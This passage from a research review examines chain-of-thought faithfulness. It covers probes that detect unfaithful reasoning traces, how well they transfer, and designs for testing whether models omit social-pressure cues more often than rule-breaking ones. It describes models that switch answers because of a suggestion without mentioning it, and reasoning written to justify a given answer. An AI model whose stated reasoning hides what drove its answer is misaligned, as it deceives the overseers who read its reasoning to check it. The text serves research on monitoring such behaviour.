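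The human labels provide only 221 unfaithful traces for these two models, so more would be useful. Angdembay and colleagues tried two ways of generating them on mathematics problems. In the first, they told a model the correct answer and asked for convincing reasoning that led to it. Probes could distinguish this reasoning from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, though only weakly in some.

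In the second, they took problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. They kept the traces where the model switched to this answer without mentioning the suggestion, 185 from Llama and 70 from Qwen. The table shows how well probes trained on one kind of trace recognised the human-labelled unfaithful traces, as the average AUROC over all layers.

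| Training traces | Llama, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Qwen, wrong answers | Qwen, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationalisations | 0.431 | 0.557 | – | 0.517 |
| Cue-induced switches | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.484 | 0.425 |
| Labelled traces, right answers | 0.529 | – | 0.546 | – |
| Labelled traces, wrong answers | – | 0.522 | – | 0.574 |

Only the 0.616 result is reliably above chance. Instructed rationalisations were the easiest to produce in a controlled way, but a probe trained on them did not work on the human-labelled traces. This is a serious problem for anyone who builds a detector from such data and reports only its performance on similar data. A model told to argue for an answer may be in quite a different state from one that does so without being told.

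The last two rows show that probes also failed to transfer between traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones. The researchers found no direction in the activations that marked unfaithful traces in both groups. They could have missed one because they had so few labelled traces, but the results are compatible with the two groups containing different kinds of unfaithfulness, perhaps mostly broken chains among the wrong answers and mostly rationalisations among the right ones.

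The successful transfer is hard to interpret because the cue-induced traces all end in right answers, yet the probe trained on them worked on labelled traces with wrong answers. Question difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this, since a probe given only the questions did not transfer (0.413). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning may not have produced the answer in either group, but they acknowledge that they have not identified the shared factor.

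The cue may also not have caused many of the traces counted as cue-induced. When the researchers gave Llama the same problems again without the cue, it solved 59% of them, so a large share of the switches could have been luck. They repeated the test with only the 47 problems that Llama failed on two further attempts. The average AUROC was similar, at 0.596, but with so few traces the result could be due to chance.

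Transfer also depended on the type of question used to produce the cue-induced traces. With logic questions instead of mathematics problems, the pattern reversed, and the probe transferred weakly for Qwen (0.553) but not for Llama. If these results hold up, a detector trained on cues would have to be rechecked for each model and type of question. Even in the best case, Llama with mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.616, so when comparing a faithful trace with an unfaithful one, the probe would rate the faithful one as more suspicious about 38% of the time.

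## Experiments that would establish a regularity

In Young's experiment, models acknowledged cues that apply social pressure less often than cues that involve breaking rules. A claim that every model does this would be specific enough to test, but Young noticed the pattern only after another prediction had failed, and tested only one wording of each cue. To confirm or refute the claim, researchers would need to state their prediction in advance and test it on new models with new cues.

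### Writing the prediction down

"Every model" can mean that each social cue is omitted more often than each rule-breaking cue in every model. That is true of only seven of the 12 models in Young's per-model rates. QwQ-32B, for example, acknowledged the professor cue in 64.9% of influenced runs, more often than the grader cue (53.7%) or the stolen-answer cue (59.2%). If the claim is instead about the average of the two cues in each group, it holds in all 12 models, though the gap is 0.3 points in Seed-1.6-Flash and 58 points in GPT-OSS-120B.

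The choice of classifier matters even more. Averaged over the two cues in each group, the pooled rates differ between the groups by 34 points with Sonnet and by less than 2 points with the second classifier. Someone who chose the version of the claim and the classifier after seeing the results could report either a success or a failure.

Registration prevents researchers from choosing their hypotheses, measures and rules for excluding runs after seeing the data. Before collecting data, they deposit a dated document that fixes all three. The document should also name the result that would refute the claim. Here, for example, the claim would be refuted if a model omitted rule-breaking cues more often, by at least 5 points, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero.

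Existing registered studies of language models show how registration is useful. *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that models' stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer. Confidence instead fell by 0.17, and the paper reports the failed prediction and labels nearly all its other results exploratory. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered one hypothesis as two-sided, so that the researchers could not later claim to have predicted whichever direction they found. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) disclosed that its researchers had seen some accuracy figures before registering. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), the researchers set thresholds and specified what would falsify their predictions before the main runs, and several predictions then failed on held-out questions.

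*IatroBench* (2026), a registered study of what models leave out of medical answers, is the closest parallel to a claim about every model, because it tested its first hypothesis separately in six models. The registered rules excluded empty outputs, but the researchers scored GPT-5.2's as omissions. Under the registered rules, five of the six models passed and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08), so a claim about every model can depend on a small scoring decision.

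None of these studies registered a prediction about whether traces acknowledge cues.

### Crossing models, questions and cues

In a factorial design, every model answers every question with every cue, so differences between the questions can't explain a difference between the cues. The questions may differ between cues again if the researchers analyze only the runs in which a cue worked. The questions should cover several tasks, such as science problems and loan decisions, since a pattern found only in multiple-choice tests may not hold elsewhere.

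Two cues per group are too few to show that the grouping matters, however many runs there are. If the grouping meant nothing, the two social cues would still have the two highest omission rates of the four one time in six. With five cues in each group, the same separation would occur by chance one time in 252. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had a similar problem, because its thousands of traces came from only eight languages. It therefore tested its result against all 40,320 ways of assigning the languages' properties among them. Researchers could test cues the same way, after asking people who haven't seen the results to sort the cues into groups.

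Each cue also needs several wordings. Young's consistency cue tells the model to reason independently but says it may want to consider its earlier response. The unethical cue tells the model to use the stolen answer. A model that followed these instructions would present the first answer as its own work and cite the source of the second, even if social pressure had no effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar cue about unauthorised access, but lets the model decide whether to use the answer. If the gap between the groups disappeared once all cues gave the same instruction, the difference in instructions would explain the gap better than social pressure does.

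Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured the effect of wording in a related experiment. They gave five models questions about images along with a user's wrong answer, varied the kind of pressure, and wrote three further paraphrases of each kind. The spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. They measured whether the model gave in to the user in its reasoning, rather than omission, but the result suggests that researchers who compare cues using one sentence each could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the cue.

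The cues also differ in how good a reason they give. An answer from the real answer key is almost certainly right, while a model's own earlier answer is weak evidence. Models might simply disclose good reasons and leave out poor ones. To separate this from social pressure, the prompt could state how reliable each source is. If a source is right with probability r, and otherwise equally likely to name any of the three wrong options, a rational reader would raise the log-odds of the suggested answer by

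ln[3r / (1 − r)]

On a four-option question, if a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its suggestion should raise the natural log odds of the suggested answer by 0 when the source is right 25% of the time and by 3.3 when it is right 90% of the time. But Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that small Qwen and Gemma models moved substantially toward a suggestion even when the prompt said that its source was right 25% of the time, or never. Researchers would therefore have to measure each cue's influence as well as state its reliability.

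Finally, some cues should point to the right answer, to test whether the contrast between the two groups depends on the cue being harmful.

### Repeated runs and two kinds of label

Young ran each combination of model, question and cue once, at a temperature of zero. With many runs per question, researchers can estimate how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue, and correct for answers that change by chance.

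Guo and colleagues took this approach much further, with up to 500 runs per question and condition. They told three small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was a certain option. On average, a given source shifted the log-odds of that option by about the same amount whether the model had previously chosen it 10% or 90% of the time. The same shift in log-odds can change a probability by very different amounts. A shift of 2 raises a probability of 10% to 45%, but one of 90% only to 99%. Equally strong cues can therefore seem to differ in strength if researchers test them on different questions.

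Their method requires 1.6 million runs per model for 800 questions with three sources and a control. An omission study could use far fewer runs, since it doesn't need the whole distribution of answers for every question.

Each trace then needs at least two labels that could be wrong for different reasons. Judges would supply one by deciding whether the trace mentions the cue and whether it gives the cue as a reason. The criteria must be equally strict for every cue. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the judge could count any reference to percentage statistics as acknowledging the metadata, while for the professor cue it looked for a reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford. People should check a sample of labels for each cue, because a judge that misses one kind of acknowledgement more often than another can create a gap by itself.

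The other label would come from editing the trace, for example by measuring direct and indirect effects, as *CASE* (2026) does. This label doesn't depend on how a judge reads the text, but it measures whether the model relies on the trace rather than whether the trace discloses the cue.

The two labels therefore needn't agree on every trace. But if models omitted social cues more often while their answers depended on the traces equally in both groups, the regularity would cover only disclosure. If the disclosure gap appeared with one judge but not with another, as in Young's data, researchers would have to settle what counts as an acknowledgement before they could report a regularity.

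Researchers who measure activations need to make further choices in advance, including which layer to use. When Wang and colleagues removed features shared by a direct answer and a chain of thought, the effect generally peaked in the middle-to-late layers and varied between models. A researcher who could choose the layer after seeing the results would have dozens of chances to find a difference between cues.

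### A regression with a term for disagreement between models

Once the researchers have labelled the runs that the cues influenced, they can fit

logit P(omission) = intercept + features + model + item + cue + model×cue

The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. It is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so adding terms never produces a probability outside the range from 0% to 100%. The terms are:

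- The intercept sets the starting rate of omission, before the other terms adjust it.
- The features are what the prediction is about, above all whether the cue applies social pressure. They can also include trace length, necessity and whether the cue points to the right answer.
- The model term allows some models to omit more of everything.
- The item term allows some questions to produce more omissions whatever the cue.
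- The cue term allows each cue to differ from the others in its group, so that one unusual cue, such as consistency, doesn't pass for a general effect of social pressure.
- The model×cue term is how far a particular model departs, for a particular cue, from what the other terms predict.

Suppose a model omits 20% of rule-breaking cues, which is a log-odds of −1.4, and social pressure adds 1.4. The model then omits 50% of social cues. A more open model that starts at −3.4 would go from omitting 3% to omitting 12%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the first model and 9 in the second, although social pressure has the same effect on the log-odds in both. Some of the variation in percentage gaps between models could therefore disappear when the gaps are measured in log-odds.

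The remaining variation goes into the model×cue term. If this term is large, each model may still omit the same cues every time, but studying one model will reveal little about what another omits. In the running example, the important part of the term is how much the effect of social pressure varies between models. Statisticians call a coefficient that varies this way a random slope, and *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) gives the general equation. If the effect averages 1 and follows a normal distribution across models, its standard deviation determines what fraction of models reverse the order.

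| Standard deviation between models | Models that reverse the order | Chance that 12 new models all follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | under 0.01% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 76% |
| 1 | 16% | 13% |
| 2 | 31% | 1% |

In Young's rates, the gap between the two groups of cues averages about 1.6 on the log-odds scale across the 12 models, with a standard deviation of about 1.25. If other models vary in the same way, roughly one in ten would have the opposite order. That is a strong tendency with exceptions, and it depends on the Sonnet judge and on these four cues.

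Related work already uses regressions of this family, called mixed-effects models. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses one with a term for each question to relate features of a trace to whether its answer is correct. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) also lets the effect of its conditions vary between questions.

Islam and colleagues come closest to the design described here. Their regression has terms for the model, the dataset, the kind of pressure and the item, and all but the item effect can differ between single-turn and multi-turn conversations. In single-turn conversations, they found a strict order of five kinds of pressure, with appeals to authority above appeals to social consensus. But two of the five models had these two kinds in the opposite order, and their order also reversed in multi-turn conversations.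 The regression has no term for the combination of model and pressure. Without that term, a regression can produce a clear overall order without showing that some models depart from it.

### Predicting models and cues left out of the fit

The researchers should test the regression on data it was not fitted to, because a regression with this many terms can fit chance patterns. They should fit the regression without one model family, predict the omission rates for that family, and repeat this for every family. Leaving out only single models would make the test too easy when a close relative remains in the data. They should do the same for cues, leaving out all wordings of a cue together.

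The predictions have to beat simple baselines. One is each model's average omission rate, which assumes that the model omits all cues equally often. For a new family, researchers could estimate this average from a small sample of runs and give the regression the same sample. The other baselines use only whether the answer is correct or how long the trace is. If cues always point to wrong answers, every influenced answer is wrong, so correctness can't help predict omissions. This is another reason to include cues that point to correct answers.

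Log loss is a suitable score:

log loss = −average of ln(probability that the forecast gave to what happened)

Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score a lot. Suppose the regression predicts that a new model will omit 60% of social cues and 20% of rule-breaking ones, while the baseline predicts 40% for both. If each group has the same number of runs, the scores depend on how often the model actually omits each kind of cue.

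| Actual omission rates (social, rule-breaking) | Model's average | Prediction from the kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20% | 0.673 | 0.587 |
| 40%, 40% | 0.673 | 0.766 |
| 20%, 60% | 0.673 | 0.945 |

In the last two rows, predictions would have been more accurate if they had ignored the pattern. The claim would fail if this happened in many left-out families, even if the average gap over all models were large. If the prediction worked for new families but not for new cues, the regularity would be specific to the cues tested, and "social pressure" would be the wrong name for it.

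Guo and colleagues ran a test of this kind for influence. For each question, they hid the model's responses to one source and predicted them from its responses to the other two. Compared with a baseline that used only the source's average effect, this reduced the error (the divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of answers) from 0.057 to 0.015 for Qwen, from 0.109 to 0.026 for Gemma and from 0.076 to 0.027 for SmolLM3.

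So when one source easily sways a model on a question, another source does too. The test was fairly easy, since the three prompts differed only in who held the opinion and no new models were tested. It also did not measure omissions. Similar success there would be notable, given how poorly detectors of unfaithful traces have transferred.

### How many cases, and how many models

Young's consistency cue influenced 650 runs across 12 models, or about 54 per model. For an acknowledgement rate of 35.5%, the 95% margin of error in a typical model is

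1.96 × √(0.355 × 0.645 / 54) = 0.128

or about 13 points. The true rate for that model could be anywhere from 23% to 48%, so many of the differences between single models could be noise.

To compare two cues with acknowledgement rates p₁ and p₂, the number of influenced runs needed for each cue is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With rates of 35.5% and 45.5%, n is 374 per cue in each model, about seven times what Young had. Since the consistency cue worked in only 11% of runs, the researchers would need about 3,400 runs with that cue in each model. The table gives the numbers for other gaps above 35.5%.

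| Gap between cues | Influenced runs per cue | Runs with a cue that works 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,474 | 13,600 |
| 10 points | 374 | 3,400 |
| 20 points | 94 | 860 |
| 40 points | 21 | 190 |

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one question are not. If each question has k influenced runs with a correlation of ρ between them, n runs provide only as much information as n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent runs. For example, if 374 runs came from 75 questions, about five each, and the correlation were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 125 independent runs. Adding questions is usually better than repeating the same ones, though comparing both cues on the same questions recovers some of the lost precision.

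A study should also estimate how much the effect varies across models and look for models that clearly reverse it, rather than require a significant result in every model. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gap in each of 12 models, its chance of detecting the gap in all 12 is only 0.8¹², or 7%, so it would nearly always reject a true regularity. Raising that 7% to 80% would take about 780 influenced runs per cue and model.

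Running the same models more times can't make up for testing too few models. If the order held without exception in 12 independent models, the data would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with exceptions in up to 22% of all models. With 30 models the limit would fall to 10%, and it would take 59 models to rule out exceptions in more than 5%. Young's 12 models come from nine families, and related models are not independent. Counting each family once raises the limit to 28%. One clear exception would refute the claim that the order holds in every model, but no feasible study could establish it.

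### Changing the suspected cause

Even a pattern that predicts how new models behave may have a different cause from the one its name suggests. The necessity of written reasoning, for example, usually varies with the topic, since mathematics questions require more of it than recall questions. Resck and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the language, testing four small open-weight models on professional translations of MMLU. They expected the models to know less in languages with little training text and therefore to rely more on what they wrote.

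In one test, another model replaced a word in the trace with its antonym. On knowledge questions, this changed the probability of the answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba ones. Among knowledge questions with valid responses in both languages, the edit changed the answer 80 times in Yoruba alone and 9 times in English alone. On reasoning questions, mostly mathematics, the counts were 73 and 40. We would expect this difference between knowledge and reasoning questions if missing knowledge forces a model to use its trace.

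The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because the models gave valid responses to only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones. When Resck and colleagues dropped the combinations of model, subject and language with fewer than 30 valid responses, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was no longer significant for this edit. They also found that models relied much more on the trace in languages where they were less confident (a correlation of −0.97), but within a language, confidence and reliance were unrelated (−0.01). A rule that predicts averages well can be useless for single traces, so a study has to register which of the two it claims to predict.

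A model can rely on a cue without disclosing it, as Resck and colleagues point out. To test what explains these omissions, researchers could keep the question and the source of the cue the same and change only how much calculation the cue requires. The professor could name option C in one version and give its position as the remainder of a multiplication in another, like the computed cues of Dhoot and colleagues. The stolen answer key could give the answer in the same two ways. If necessity explains disclosure, omission rates should fall for both sources as the calculation gets harder for the model. If the rates stayed the same, necessity would not explain disclosure. METR's results under its strict standard make that outcome quite possible.

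Comparing checkpoints from different points in training can test Young's explanation, which attributes the pattern to training models to judge independently and to flag violations. If so, the gap between the two groups should be small before this training and grow during it. A gap of the same size from the start would count against the explanation, though it could still be a regularity.

Each checkpoint also needs runs without the cue, because training changes a model's answers even when nobody suggests one. Guo and colleagues write the final effect of a cue on the log-odds of the suggested answer as A + B − C. A is the effect before training, B is how much training raises the log-odds with the cue present, and C is how much it raises them with the cue absent. If A is 0.5, B is 1.5 and C is 0.4, the final effect is 1.6. Someone who measured only the runs with the cue would attribute the whole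 1.5 increase to the model becoming easier to sway.

Checkpoints can also differ in which questions the cue influences, which would by itself change the omission rate. Using cues that nearly always change the answer reduces this problem. In one condition of *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models followed a document that contradicted their earlier answer in 95% to 99% of runs. An omission rate from such runs covers almost the same questions for every model, though a cue this strong may be unusually easy to acknowledge.

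The most direct check is to train a model so that the cause of its answers is known. Guo and colleagues did this with a small transformer and 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers. The model saw a question's identifier and sometimes a hint from one of two sources, then wrote a short sequence of states and an answer. At first, only one source was informative. The researchers then rewarded the model equally for following either, and it began to follow the uninformative source to a substantial extent. The reward must have caused this, since that source had carried no information. But the sequences the model writes contain only states, so it cannot acknowledge or omit a source.

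A version for omissions would start with a language model that writes ordinary reasoning. Researchers would make many copies and randomly assign each to be rewarded for following either a social cue or a rule-breaking cue, without grading the reasoning trace. They would stop training when both cues changed the answer equally often, then measure how often each kind of copy left its cue out of the trace. Any difference in omission rates could then no longer be explained by one cue having a stronger influence. If there were no difference, the original pattern would probably have come from the strength of the influence or the wording of the cues. The result might not carry over to influences that arise without such training, just as probes trained on instructed rationalisations failed on ordinary traces. Researchers would therefore still have to test the pattern on released models.
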